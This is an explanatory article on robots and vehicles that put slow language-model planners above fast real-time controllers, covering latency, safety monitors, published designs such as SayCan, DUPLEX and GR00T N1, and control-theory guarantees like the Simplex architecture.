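# Language-model planners above real-time controllers in vehicles and robots

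## What the layers do and why they run at different speeds

Some robots and vehicles use a large language model to decide what to do, and separate, faster software to do it. The language model works out what a request means and picks a destination or a series of steps, which can take from a fraction of a second to several minutes. The faster software runs on the machine and keeps it balanced, on its path and clear of obstacles, usually by issuing tens or hundreds of commands a second. Engineers divide the work because the models that interpret language best are generally too slow to control movement directly, and the fast controllers cannot interpret unfamiliar instructions.

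### From a request to a motor

When a passenger in a driverless car says "take me to the clinic entrance", the request goes first to the planner, which is the slow layer. The planner is either a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input. It must decide which door counts as the entrance, whether a car may stop there, and which manoeuvres lead to it. It might output a short list of steps: drive to the second gate, turn into the drop-off lane, stop beside the sliding doors. A step may name a skill, a ready-made routine such as "change lane" or, for a robot arm, "grasp".

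The local controller is the fast software on the car that turns the planner's goal or path into steering, throttle and brake commands. It compares the path with the car's measured position and speed, computes a correction, and sends it to the motors. In a common method called model predictive control (MPC), the controller optimises a trajectory over a short future period, carries out only the first step, and then repeats the calculation with new measurements. Some machines also use a vision-language-action model (VLA), which developers train to turn images and instructions into motion. It can do some of the work of either layer.

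Published rates for the slow layer vary widely. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reports delays of seconds to minutes for calls to a remotely hosted language model. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes a model that resets a controller's goals and limits at intervals of seconds to minutes, while the controller runs in milliseconds. VLAs are faster. *A Dual Process VLA* (Han, Kim and Jang, 2024) lists 1 to 3 Hz (cycles per second) for the 55-billion-parameter version of RT-2 and 6 Hz for OpenVLA, compared with about 50 Hz for small models trained only to produce motion. Newer hardware does not necessarily close the gap, because the models grow too. *Asynchronous Fast-Slow Vision-Language-Action Policies for Whole-Body Robotic Manipulation*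 (2025) describes larger VLMs as increasingly unable to meet real-time control requirements.

Balance needs the highest rates. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) describes a humanoid with a 50 Hz control model above a 500 Hz motor interface, and *WB-WAM* (2026) reports the same rates for another humanoid system. The gap between layers varies between systems. Figure's Helix runs its VLM at 7 to 9 Hz above a 200 Hz motion model, according to *Leap-VLA* (2026), while the two layers of *NebulaVLA* (2026) run at about 10 Hz and 20 Hz.

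Some stated rates are targets. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) gives 30 Hz as the intended rate for a small robot arm, but the rate measured in bench tests was 18.5 to 19.9 Hz. Each prediction contains ten actions, so at the measured rate a movement meant to last a third of a second would take about half a second.

### How far the machine moves while the planner works

Latency is the time between asking a component for an answer and receiving it. Multiplying latency by speed gives the distance the machine covers while it waits. To use round numbers for illustration, a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 60 m while a planner takes 2 s to answer, but only 0.3 m between commands from a 100 Hz controller. The controller sends 200 commands before the planner's answer arrives, so a planner this slow should not steer the car directly.

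Staleness, the age of the information behind a plan still in use, is usually greater than the latency alone. Each plan describes the scene as it was when the planner started working on it, and the car uses that plan until the next one replaces it. If the planner takes 2 s and restarts as soon as it finishes, each plan is 2 s old when it arrives and 4 s old when the next one arrives, by which time the car has moved 120 m. If the planner starts only every 10 s, a plan can reach an age of 12 s, or 360 m of travel. In general, the maximum age is the latency plus the time between successive plans.

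A high command rate can hide the same problem. The model in *WB-WAM* predicts 32 steps of movement from one camera image, and the robot plays back the first 20 at 20 Hz before the model processes a new image. During that second, the motors receive 500 commands, all to carry out movement predicted from an image that is at least a second old by the end. The 50 Hz layer uses fresh readings of the robot's own body, which help it stay upright, but those readings won't show that somebody has moved the box the robot is reaching for.

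Whether two seconds is too long depends on how quickly the surroundings change. In *On Three-Layer Architectures*, Gat (1998) measures "fast" and "slow" against that rate, so a planner that is too slow for a motorway may be quick enough for a robot sorting blocks on an undisturbed table. An earlier paper on Gat's own robot software, *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture*, gives elevator doors and oncoming trucks as examples of things that keep moving while a theorem prover runs.

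### Where the safety monitor sits

A safety monitor is a component that checks the plan or the motion and can block, change or replace it. Designers can put one between the planner and the local controller, to check a plan before the machine acts on it, or between the local controller and the motors, to check individual commands. A monitor in the second position must be fast, with only 10 milliseconds for each decision if the controller runs at 100 Hz. Many designs need both monitors, since a machine following a sensible route can still swerve dangerously.

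One type of monitor, the safety filter, changes a command as little as possible to keep the machine inside a defined safe set. For the car, that set might contain every combination of speed and distance from which it can still brake in time. Du and Chan adopt the principle that all of a language model's outputs should pass through such filters before the machine carries them out. When no small change to a command would keep the machine safe, it needs a fallback, a prepared safe action such as stopping or landing. The Simplex architecture, an established way to provide this, hands control from a complex controller to a simpler trusted one.

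A fast monitor mostly works with positions and speeds, so it can miss semantic hazards, which are dangers that depend on what things mean and not only on where they are. For example, the space in front of the clinic doors may be empty, level and wide enough for the car but also be where ambulances unload, or a drone's landing pad may be on fire. Recognising such a hazard may take a language model or VLM, which adds latency to the check.

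### When the planner runs

The simplest choice is to call the planner once, before the task. *HALO* (2026), a system for robots that work alongside people, computes a path at the start of each episode from a static map, using either a VLM or a conventional route-finding algorithm. A middle layer then issues a movement command twice a second, and a 50 Hz controller follows each command for 25 cycles while keeping the humanoid balanced. The robot never waits for the planner while moving, but the original path does not account for a chair later pushed into the corridor. Similarly, Han and colleagues' system calls its large model only when the instruction changes, on the assumption that the scene stays much the same until the robot has finished. In a simulated kitchen, this cut the average computing time per step from 0.253 s for the large model alone to 0.03 s.

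Calling the planner at intervals limits how old a plan can get, but many of the calls return nothing new. Liu and colleagues combined the two methods in an agent for *Overcooked*, a cooperative cooking video game. The large model interprets each human command once, then checks periodically whether the agent has completed it. While the large model is interpreting the command, a smaller model acts on the player's raw words so that the agent isn't idle. A wrong guess in those seconds would do less harm in a game than in a car.

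The remaining option is event-driven replanning, in which the system calls the planner when a stated condition occurs, such as a blocked lane or a failed grasp. This reduces the number of planner calls and can bring a quick response, but only to events that some faster component detects. In the 1990s, Gat argued that because no routine on a real robot succeeds every time, engineers should write fast-layer routines that reliably detect their own failures, so that slower layers can correct them.

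### Layered robots before language models

Engineers separated planning from motion long before language models existed. Between 1966 and 1972, the research institute SRI built Shakey, a wheeled robot that a large computer controlled by radio. In *Shakey the Robot*, Nilsson (1984) describes five levels. The lowest was the vehicle and its communication links. The second was simple actions such as "roll" and "tilt", and the third was packaged routines such as "push" and "go to", which closely resemble today's skills. Above these, a planner named STRIPS assembled routines into a sequence, and an executive program started and monitored each routine. Shakey operated among painted blocks on a flat floor, where nothing like traffic required it to react quickly.

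By the mid-1980s, robots were usually designed to sense, then plan, then act. Gat points out two weaknesses in this design, which are that the world may change during planning, and that if one step turns out unexpectedly, the robot carries out the later steps in a situation they weren't planned for. Researchers called the second problem "running researcher syndrome" because they had to chase the robot to reach its emergency stop button.

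Rodney Brooks proposed a different arrangement, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). The bottom layer only avoided contact with objects, and further layers added wandering, exploring and eventually planning. A higher layer could override the outputs of a lower one, but the lower one never stopped running, so if the higher layer was late, the robot still behaved sensibly, though it did simpler things. Designers still want this property in a local controller. However, the approach had trouble with longer tasks. Gat found no record of Herbert, a can-collecting robot built this way, ever completing its task flawlessly.

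At least three groups then independently developed a three-layer compromise. A fast controller handled feedback, a slow "deliberator" handled planning and search, and a "sequencer" between them chose which behaviour to run next. Gat's robot Alfred used this design at a 1993 contest and was the only entrant to complete the coffee-delivery event. One rule in its fast layer ran at all times, without the planner's approval. It stopped the robot for a near obstacle, slowed it for a more distant one, and let it speed up only gradually once the way was clear.

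### SayCan and Inner Monologue

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan et al., 2022) introduced SayCan, a Google system that used a language model as the planner for a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. For each available skill, the language model estimated how likely it was to be a useful next step, given the instruction and the steps so far. A separate learned function estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from the robot's current situation. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, ran the skill with the highest product, and repeated this until the best choice was "done".

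If someone asks a robot for help with a spilled drink, the language model might give "pick up the sponge" a score of 0.6 and "find a sponge" 0.3 (all numbers here are invented). If no sponge is in view, their chances of success might be 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each pair gives 0.06 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first.

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, counting a result as a success if two of three human raters agreed that it was. SayCan's plans were lists of plain phrases that anyone could read. In a mock kitchen, it chose a correct plan for 84% of the instructions and successfully carried out 74% of all instructions. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%, so about a quarter of the correct plans there did not end in success.

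SayCan had no direct way to detect that a skill had failed. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added text to the planner's prompt after each step, reporting whether the skill had worked and which objects were present, so the planner could retry or choose something else. Over 120 kitchen trials, some with people deliberately interfering, the success rate rose from 30.8% for SayCan to 48.7% with reports of skill success and 60.4% with object reports as well. People supplied the object reports, so the last figure does not measure a fully automatic system. The success detector also made mistakes, and the planner sometimes ignored the feedback and proposed skills for objects that were not there.

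Both layers have since become more general. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents a Google model that adds video understanding and the coordination of tools and several robots. The motion model in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) controls an entire humanoid. *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reported that dexterity still lagged. Google listed dexterity among the improvements for the next version in November, introduced in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026).

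### The trade-off between speed and oversight

A slow layer can work through more information than a fast one and leaves a plan that people can inspect, but it acts on older information. The fast layer has fresh measurements, but no person can review 100 steering commands a second.

This matters for oversight, the ability to see, check and stop what the machine will do. A passenger or remote operator can see "turn into the drop-off lane" and object before the car turns. However, an approved plan can still be carried out badly, as in SayCan's failed executions. Huang and colleagues found that when a person said "please stop", the planner chose "done", although nobody had given it an example of doing so. This is encouraging, but a stop request that goes through the planner takes effect only at the planner's speed. With a 2 s planner, the car at 30 m/s would travel 60 m before it began to brake.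 A stop button connected to the 100 Hz controller could start the braking within about 0.3 m.

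## Published designs: what the planner passes to the controller

The form of the planner's message limits what a safety monitor between the two layers can check. SayCan's planner sends the name of a skill. Other planners send a formal description of the task, a driving directive or setting, a path, or a list of numbers from inside the model.

| What the planner sends | What the controller does with it | What a monitor can check | What a wrong message can cause |
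|---|---|---|---|
| A named skill, often with parameters | Runs the matching routine | Whether the skill exists and its values are within limits | The robot performs the wrong routine correctly |
| A formal task description | Carries out the steps that a solver derives from it | Grammar, object types, and whether any plan exists | A sound plan for a room that differs from the real one |
| A directive or planner setting | Favours certain manoeuvres, or switches between motion planners | Whether it is on the permitted list and fits the map | An unnecessary or badly timed manoeuvre |
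| A path | Follows it and corrects for drift | Clearance, sharpness of turns and speed, before the machine moves | The machine drives smoothly to the wrong place |
| A vector of internal model activity | Feeds it to a motion model along with new sensor readings | Little except its size and age, so the monitor has to watch the motion | The robot reaches for the wrong object without any readable warning |

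Most of the evidence on these interfaces comes from papers by the people who designed them. A design's success on tasks its designers chose shows that it is feasible, but not how reliable it would be in daily use. In their review of language models in factory control, *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation*, Bahrpeyma and Reichelt (2026) rate reported performance, formal guarantees and engineering maturity separately, and never treat success in tests as a guarantee. Their maturity scale runs from concepts through simulations and physical tests to operational use. Of the main designs below, one is a concept, four have results from simulations or offline benchmarks, and one, GR00T N1, has also controlled a physical robot.

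### Named skills with typed parameters

A skill name such as "grasp" leaves out many details, including how hard to grip, which matters for a robot that handles both eggs and saucepans. Designers can add parameters to the name, each with a type, a unit and a permitted range. HomeBody, a more recent robot system than SayCan, also has a library of named skills.

*A Biomimetic Dual-Brain Architecture for Robotics* (Liang, 2026) proposes a strict version in which the planner fills in a "contract". The robot's control software supplies the list of skills and the limits for each parameter. A contract for fetching a cup might contain a "move" step with a target position and top speed, followed by a "grasp" step with a force in newtons.

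Local software then checks that the contract has the right fields and data types, that each skill exists on this robot, and that each value is within its range. If the gripper's limit is 40 N, a request for 500 N fails the last check. If the contract passes, the software converts it into a movement, which then goes through a safety filter.

According to Liang, the filter's guarantee holds only if the model of the robot is accurate, the sensor readings arrive in time, and a safe command exists. If the cameras miss an obstacle, both the plan and the filter can fail. The fixed list of skills also limits what the robot can do, and may not be enough for liquids, soft objects or complicated two-handed work.

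One useful feature is a measure of the average amount by which the filter changes the robot's commands during a task. A record of success alone would not show whether the robot succeeded only because the filter corrected it throughout. Liang proposes storing this measure with each attempt and fine-tuning the planner on contracts that succeeded with little correction. However, a perception error could cause a failed task to be recorded as a success.

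The paper proposes an evaluation protocol but reports no results. Three of its proposed baselines would help test typed interfaces in general. The first applies only basic checks on the contract, the second also enforces the parameter limits, and the third adds the full safety filter. Comparing their violation rates would show how much of the protection comes from the message format and how much from the filter.

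### DUPLEX: the model extracts facts and a solver plans

*DUPLEX* (Hua, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses the language model only to extract facts from a description of the task and the surroundings. A conventional search program, the solver, then works out the plan.

Suppose the task is to put an apple on a plate. A small language model lists the objects (apple, table, plate), the starting state (the apple is on the table) and the goal (the apple is on the plate). A script that uses no language model copies these facts into a file in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard notation for planning problems. Engineers write a second file by hand, which lists the available actions, what must be true before each one (its preconditions) and what each one changes. The solver then searches for a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold just before it runs and the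 final state satisfies the goal.

If the solver finds no plan, its error messages go to a larger model, GPT-4o, which edits the facts so that the solver can try again. These failures often occur because the small model left out a fact, such as that the microwave door is closed. This is a form of event-driven replanning, triggered by the solver's failure.

Hua and colleagues tested DUPLEX on 160 tasks from eight planning-competition domains and on 600 runs of household tasks. They counted a run as successful if the solver found a plan in time and a check confirmed that the plan could be executed and reached the goal.

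| Method | Competition tasks | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writes the plan | 11.9% | 27.2% |
| GPT-4o writes the whole PDDL problem file, solver plans | 71.9% | 20.0% |
| DUPLEX without the repair model | 83.8% | 50.9% |
| DUPLEX | 97.5% | 83.5% |

In the household tasks, adding a solver made the results worse when GPT-4o had to write the whole problem file, and the formal notation helped only when the model didn't have to write it. Even the full system failed in about 30% of the cleaning and home-office runs. No robot moved in any of these tests. The time limits of 60 seconds for the language model and 500 seconds for the solver suit planning before a task begins, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the repair loop may be too slow for real-time control.

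The solver can guarantee that a plan is correct given the file, but the file may not match the room. If the small model records the wrong cup as the one the person wants, the solver will find a valid plan for fetching that cup, and the repair model won't run because nothing has failed. The repair loop can also leave errors in the file, because it stops when the problem becomes solvable, and a false fact can make it solvable. If the model adds "the door is open" when the door is shut, the robot won't detect the error until it gets there. A monitor could catch this by comparing each fact with the camera image, which is practical because the facts are short and specific.

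### Agentic Fast-Slow Planning: from a directive to a path

A car cannot always wait for a solver to finish. *Bridging Large-Model Reasoning and Real-Time Control via Agentic Fast-Slow Planning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) describes a driving system with several handovers, each at a different speed.

In the first design, the handover is a scene summary that a small VLM on the car produces from the front camera image. It lists objects with each one's category, distance, direction and position in the image. Chen and colleagues trained the VLM on 50,000 frames from CARLA, a driving simulator. Its category error rate was 0.04% on 1,000 test frames from the same simulator, though real streets would probably be harder.

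The car sends the list to a larger language model in the cloud. This model rates the risk from each obstacle and returns a short sequence of directives such as "left, keep, right", plus a driving style that sets the target speed. In 48 test scenes it took 4.13 s on average, compared with 10.24 s for a VLM that worked from the image directly. The two models' directives had an average match score of 0.73, which measures their agreement but not the quality of the manoeuvres.

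The directives then influence a path search. The search uses A*, a route-finding algorithm that Nilsson, of the Shakey project, published with two colleagues in 1968. A* divides the road into cells, here 3 m square, and gives each cell it reaches a score:

f = g + h

Here g is the cost of the route so far and h is the estimated remaining cost. The search extends the route with the lowest score first. Chen and colleagues add a "semantic" cost to g, which depends on how well each step fits the current directive. A step that carries out the directive reduces this cost. Delaying the directive or repeating it unnecessarily adds a small penalty, and moving the opposite way adds a large one.

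Suppose the directive is "left", a step straight ahead costs 3 and a diagonal step costs 4.2. In one published example, the initial settings were a discount of 5, a penalty of 1 for delay and a penalty of 5 for a contrary move. With these settings, the step to the left costs 4.2 − 5 = −0.8, which the algorithm raises to a tiny positive number because it does not allow negative costs. Going straight costs 3 + 1 = 4, and going right costs 4.2 + 5 = 9.2. The search goes left if that cell is free, but if a parked van is there, it goes straight and tries left again further along.

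These are soft costs, so the search prefers paths that follow the directive but can still go around obstacles. Chen and colleagues argue that this lets the car recover from a mistaken directive. However, they accept a path only if it has completed every directive by the time it reaches the goal, so the search can delay a mistaken "left" but can't omit it.

No single set of penalties suits every road, so another language-model loop adjusts them. In the published example, the first path turned too early, so the model reduced the delay penalty from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0.3. The turns then lined up with the obstacles, and the system saved those settings for similar scenes. Each adjustment requires another model call, which increases the planner's latency.

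The finished path goes to an MPC controller, which runs at 10 Hz and looks 3 s ahead. It chooses steering and throttle commands that keep the car close to the path without using more control effort than necessary, and it must keep the car a minimum distance from every known obstacle. The controller can also follow a simpler path computed on the car, so the car need not stop while the cloud model is running.

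A path is easy to monitor because software can measure its clearance and the sharpness of its turns before the car moves. The scene summary is the weak point, because if it omits an object, the language model may direct the car straight at that object. The MPC distance limit helps only if the object is on the controller's own obstacle list.

#### The driving tests

Chen and colleagues compared the full system with MPC alone and with ordinary A* plus MPC. The simulated car had a target speed of 4.2 m/s (15 km/h) and had to pass seven obstacles on a course of about 85 m. One of the three maps was accurate, and the other two showed the obstacles enlarged and offset from their true positions. The team ran each case ten times with the same MPC controller, so any differences came from the path given to the controller.

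| Map | MPC alone | A* and MPC | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 17.04 s, 6.30 m | 17.26 s, 6.22 m | 14.85 s, 3.72 m |
| Shifted 2 m | 16.80 s, 6.26 m | 16.63 s, 4.17 m | 15.02 s, 3.23 m |
| Shifted 1.5 m and 1 m | 16.90 s, 6.25 m | 16.62 s, 5.92 m | 14.73 s, 3.42 m |

Each cell gives the finish time and the largest sideways deviation. On average, the full system finished about 12% sooner than MPC alone and had a 45% smaller maximum deviation. On the map with the 2 m shift, however, ordinary A* had a slightly smaller average deviation than the full system, at 0.98 m compared with 1.01 m.

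The results cover only successful runs. Chen and colleagues state that MPC alone succeeded every time but give no success rate for their own system, so its better times could leave out some failed runs. The low speed also helps. At 4.2 m/s the car travels 17 m during an average call to the cloud model, and the call takes more than a quarter as long as the whole run. The team leaves checking directives to future work.

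### Scheduling several motion planners

Besides issuing directives, a language model can change the driving software's settings or choose which motion planner is in control. In *Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (April 2026) distinguish three ways of doing this. In the simplest, the model adjusts settings once, at the start of the drive. If told to "drive safely", it might make the controller give more weight to safety. A monitor can check that the weight is within limits, but a poor choice affects the whole journey, and a fixed setting can't carry out a sequence such as slowing down, changing lanes and stopping. Alternatively, the model can make decisions throughout the drive, but this takes many model calls and can lead to inconsistent choices.

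Liu and colleagues use a third method, in which the model writes a script in a single call, based on the passenger's words and a text description of the traffic. If a passenger says "I feel unsafe", the model might choose a left lane change, then acceleration, then lane keeping. The script assigns each behaviour to one of five MPC planners, for lane keeping, left and right lane changes, acceleration and braking. It also sets triggers for switching between them, for example from braking to a right lane change once the gap exceeds 20 m. Fast software checks for the triggers, and a separate controller turns the active planner's trajectory into vehicle commands.

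A monitor can read the whole script before the car acts on it and confirm that the planners exist and that the triggers refer to things the car can measure. It would have more trouble telling whether "I feel unsafe" meant that the passenger wanted to change lanes.

To test the system, Liu and colleagues paired 1,050 passenger instructions with scenes in nuPlan, a simulator based on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. They collected some instructions from real people and used commercial language models to generate more, then screened them all by hand. About 70% of the instructions called for risky sideways manoeuvres such as overtaking or pulling over.

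Understanding the instructions was itself difficult, and only the three largest models tested identified the intent more than 85% of the time. Removing the description of the traffic lowered the score of one of these, DeepSeek-V3, from 0.86 to 0.78.

The scheduling system carried out 84% of instructions, compared with 51% for a system that called the language model repeatedly and 28% for one that used the model to change the objective of a learned trajectory generator. All three used the same language model and behaviour sequences, so the gap comes more from how they carried out the instructions than from how they interpreted them. The scheduling system finished 99% of scenes without a collision, compared with 92% and 82% for the other two. A replay of the recorded human drives scored only 86%, which suggests these figures depend partly on how the simulator handles the surrounding traffic.

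Liu and colleagues also artificially delayed the model's answers. The car completed fewer instructions as the delay grew, but its safety scores stayed about the same because the fast planners kept running. This supports separating the layers, at least in simulation.

### Learned interfaces that people cannot read

A person can read what the planner sends in the designs described so far, but not in many VLAs. Two surveys from 2025, *OpenHelix* and *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, use the term "dual-system" for models that join a slow VLM to a fast motion model. According to the second survey, the main difference from hierarchical systems is that dual-system models produce no interpretable intermediate output. *OpenHelix* traces the approach to an earlier model, LCB.

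DP-VLA, the system by Han and colleagues that runs its large model only when the instruction changes, is a simple example. The large model takes the instruction and one camera image and produces a vector of 4,096 numbers. The small motion model receives the same vector at every step until the next instruction, together with new images from three cameras and the arm's current position. In symbols, the action at time t is

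a(t) = f(o(t), s(t), z)

where o is what the cameras show, s is the state of the robot, and z is the vector. Only z stays fixed. If someone moves the mug, the new images show it, but z still reflects the old scene.

In 24 simulated kitchen tasks, the combination succeeded 57.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the small model with an ordinary text encoder and 9.8% for the large model alone. But it did worse than the small model on seven of the tasks. For example, success at turning off the stove fell from 24% to 16%. An engineer could check a readable message for a wrong instruction, but with 4,096 numbers it's hard to tell whether the vector was misleading or the motion model used it badly. Han and colleagues chose which internal numbers to pass by trying four options and comparing success rates, which ranged from 49.0% to 54.3%.

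*GR00T N1* (2025), which presents NVIDIA's humanoid robot model, joins the two parts more closely. Its VLM runs at 10 Hz and its motion model at 120 Hz, and NVIDIA trained them together. The motion model takes as input the activity of the VLM's twelfth layer, partway through the network, so the robot acts without the VLM putting a plan into words. The motion model starts with random numbers and uses this input to refine them in four steps into a batch of 16 actions. NVIDIA found that using the middle layer instead of the last one was faster and led to more successes.

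On a real GR-1 humanoid, the model averaged a 76.8% success rate, compared with 46.4% for Diffusion Policy, an established method of learning motion from demonstrations. The tasks were mainly short tabletop jobs, most with ten trials each. The two systems also differed in their pretraining, so the result does not isolate the effect of the interface.

In one example, the team asked the robot to put a red apple, which was to the left of its hands, in a basket. The original model picked up the apple with the left hand and passed it to the right. After further training on demonstrations that used only the right hand, the model failed to do this. The instruction was the same both times, and no readable message showed that the robot had lost the ability.

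*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) applies a similar interface to simulated driving. A 7-billion-parameter VLM runs slowly and passes internal states from each of its layers to a faster part. According to the paper, earlier driving systems often ran the large model on every other step and repeated the last command in between, so half of their commands ignored the newest observations. The faster part avoids this, but the message it receives is even larger and no easier to read.

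Recent NVIDIA releases put more explicit reasoning back into the system. NVIDIA (2026) describes GR00T N1.7, released in April, as reasoning about tasks and subtasks. *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that GR00T 2, introduced in November, predicts future camera images as well as actions. A separate reasoning model above it plans and checks, while GR00T 2 carries out the movements and recovers from errors. In repeated assembly of three kinds of toy, the robot succeeded 97 or 98 times out of 100 with each kind. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) describes another approach, in which general AI agents write interpretable code for robots. Both approaches can give people a plan or code to inspect above the level of learned motion. The predicted images might also help, since a monitor could compare them with later camera images.

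### Is a narrow interface safer?

Designers often argue that a narrow, typed interface is safer than a free-form one, and they are clearly right about some errors. A planner that can send only registered skills with bounded values cannot call a skill that does not exist or command a force that would break the gripper. Simple code can check such a message almost instantly, and the log shows which skill and values the planner sent, whereas a learned vector offers neither advantage.

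The argument is weaker when a command is valid but wrong for the situation. "Move the cup to the shelf" may pass every check in Liang's contract even if the cup is full and a laptop lies underneath. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models*, a paper on two-armed robots, gives moving liquids above electronics as an example of a semantic hazard.

Liu and colleagues argue that their system stays safe despite bad instructions or model errors, because every action comes from a planner with built-in safety constraints. But when they tested each planner alone in driving experiments, the car finished 57% of scenes without a collision using the acceleration planner, compared with 99% when the script switched between planners. This is an extreme case, since no sensible system would accelerate through every scene. Still, "accelerate" is one of the five permitted commands, and a monitor that only checked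 commands against the list would have accepted it each time.

The value of advice also depends on timing, since a directive that helps can become harmful a few seconds later. *ASSCG* (2026), a study of driving systems with fast and slow planners, identifies periods when the slow model's guidance improves the driving and periods when it makes the driving worse.

A narrow vocabulary can also exclude the best manoeuvre. The path search in Agentic Fast-Slow Planning accepts only "left", "right" and "keep". If a child runs after a ball between two parked cars, it may be best to stop and wait, but the language model has no directive for that. It can only choose a slower driving style and rely on the MPC controller to brake. Liu and colleagues include braking among their five behaviours, which makes their vocabulary slightly larger and their interface probably safer.

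Adding conditions to commands helps more than shortening the list of commands. "Change to the right lane when the gap exceeds 20 m" is safer than "change to the right lane", because fast software can check the gap just before the lane change. Some planners also attach expiry conditions to a plan, so that the controller stops using it when the scene changes. Conditions cover only the events that a person or the model included, which Liu and colleagues name as a limit of their triggers. A script that waits for a 20 m gap will start the lane change when the gap appears, even if an ambulance is coming up behind, unless another trigger or the motion planner accounts for the ambulance.

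## What control theory can guarantee

Control theory aims to prove that the machine stays within stated limits even when the planner is late or wrong, which is a stronger result than conditions attached to single commands can give. Such proofs exist for several ways of combining a planner, a monitor and a controller. Each proof is about a mathematical model of the machine, so it applies to the real machine only if the model's assumptions hold there.

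### The planner as a slow adjustment to a fast controller

Du and Chan model the combination as a system with two timescales. The planner supplies a set of parameters, written θ, which might include a target speed, a limit or the name of a driving mode. The local controller computes each command u from the machine's measured state x and the current θ:

u(t) = κ(x(t); θ)

Here κ is the control law, the rule that turns measurements into commands. The controller keeps using the last θ until the planner sends a new one. Engineers call this a zero-order hold.

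In this model, the planner resembles an unreliable component on a network, and control theorists already have methods for those.

| What the planner does | Equivalent in a networked control system | Effect on θ |
|---|---|---|
| Answers slowly | Delay | θ reflects an earlier scene |
| Fails to answer | Lost packet | The old θ stays in force |
| Gives a plausible but false answer | Disturbance | θ is wrong, and the controller uses it |
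| Outputs text, in discrete units | Rounding | θ can take only certain values |
| Answers at irregular times | Event-triggered sampling | The age of θ varies |

To analyse false answers, Du and Chan split θ into the ideal value θ* and an error δ, so that θ = θ* + δ. They then assume that κ is Lipschitz continuous in θ, which means that changing θ by some amount changes the command by at most L times that amount, for a fixed number L. It follows that

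‖Δκ‖ ≤ L‖δ‖

where Δκ is the resulting error in the command and the bars denote size. Consider a cruise controller that accelerates a car by 0.5 m/s² for every 1 m/s it is below the target speed, so that L is 0.5 per second. If the right target is 10 m/s and the planner sends 12 m/s, then δ is 2 m/s and the acceleration command is wrong by 1 m/s².

The remaining step uses input-to-state stability, a property of control loops in which a limited disturbance causes only a limited deviation. The cruise controller has this property. The effect of the car's starting speed fades, and the car settles at 12 m/s, 2 m/s too fast. A limit on the planner's error therefore limits the error in the car's motion.

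Du and Chan call this result "a design template, not a theorem". To turn it into a theorem for a particular machine, engineers must prove that the control loop is stable in this sense, find L, and establish how large δ can be. They can often do the first two, but nobody has a general way to bound δ for a language model. The template assumes that large errors are rare, in the form P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε), where β(ε) is an upper limit on the probability of an error larger than ε. A language model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer, so engineers cannot read β from the model's probabilities. Du and Chan regard bounding this error as the field's most important open theoretical problem. They see promise in conformal prediction, a statistical method that lets a planner defer a decision when its uncertainty is high, but it does not yet give the uniform bound that the template needs.

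Even a known β might give little assurance. At a 1% chance of an excessive error per call and one call every 10 s, the car would receive three or four such errors an hour on average. A fixed range for each parameter, as in Liang's contracts, gives a firmer bound because it does not depend on the model. If the software rejects every target speed outside 0 to 15 m/s, δ cannot exceed 15 m/s, though a permitted speed can still be too fast for the road.

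The inequality is also more useful for continuous parameters, such as a target speed, than for discrete ones, such as a choice between "left" and "right". A small error in the target speed has a small effect, but there is no small error in a choice between left and right, and the L for such a choice may be so large that the inequality allows anything the steering can physically do.

Staleness adds a further error. If traffic ahead is slowing so that the ideal target falls by 1 m/s every second, a perfect answer is 4 m/s too high after 4 s. For this reason, the deviation allowed by the template grows with the time between calls. Event-triggered control offers one way to choose that time. The system calls the planner again when

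‖x(t_k) − x(t)‖ ≥ σ‖x(t)‖

where x(t_k) is the state at the last call and σ is a chosen threshold. As with other event-driven replanning, each answer still arrives one latency late.

Du and Chan's survey finds that guarantees weaken as the language model moves closer to the fast loop. When a model writes controller code offline, engineers can verify the code by ordinary methods before any machine runs it. When a model sets θ during operation, the inner loop can keep its own stability proof. RT-2, which outputs robot actions directly, has essentially no formal guarantee. Du and Chan found almost no stability proofs that include the language model across the systems they surveyed.

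### Simplex: a verified controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture does not need a bound on δ because it assumes nothing about the quality of the planner's output. It combines an untrusted controller, which may be very capable, with a simple controller that engineers have verified. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the verified controller when necessary.

The decision to switch controllers depends on the recoverable region, which is the set of states from which the verified controller can still bring the machine to safety. The untrusted controller may continue only if the machine will still be in this region at the next check. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 m to stop. If the module checks every 0.1 s, the car covers 2 m between checks. The module must therefore switch controllers when an obstacle is 42 m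 away, or slightly further to allow for acceleration between checks. The calculation is the same whether a language model, a neural network or a person chose the car's speed.

*ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models that advise industrial operators, cites Simplex as a precedent for treating a high-performing AI component as untrusted. Black-Box Simplex, a variant for controllers whose internal workings are unavailable, checks each proposed sequence of commands while the machine is running and uses a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer as the last line of defence for vehicles and robots that use language models.

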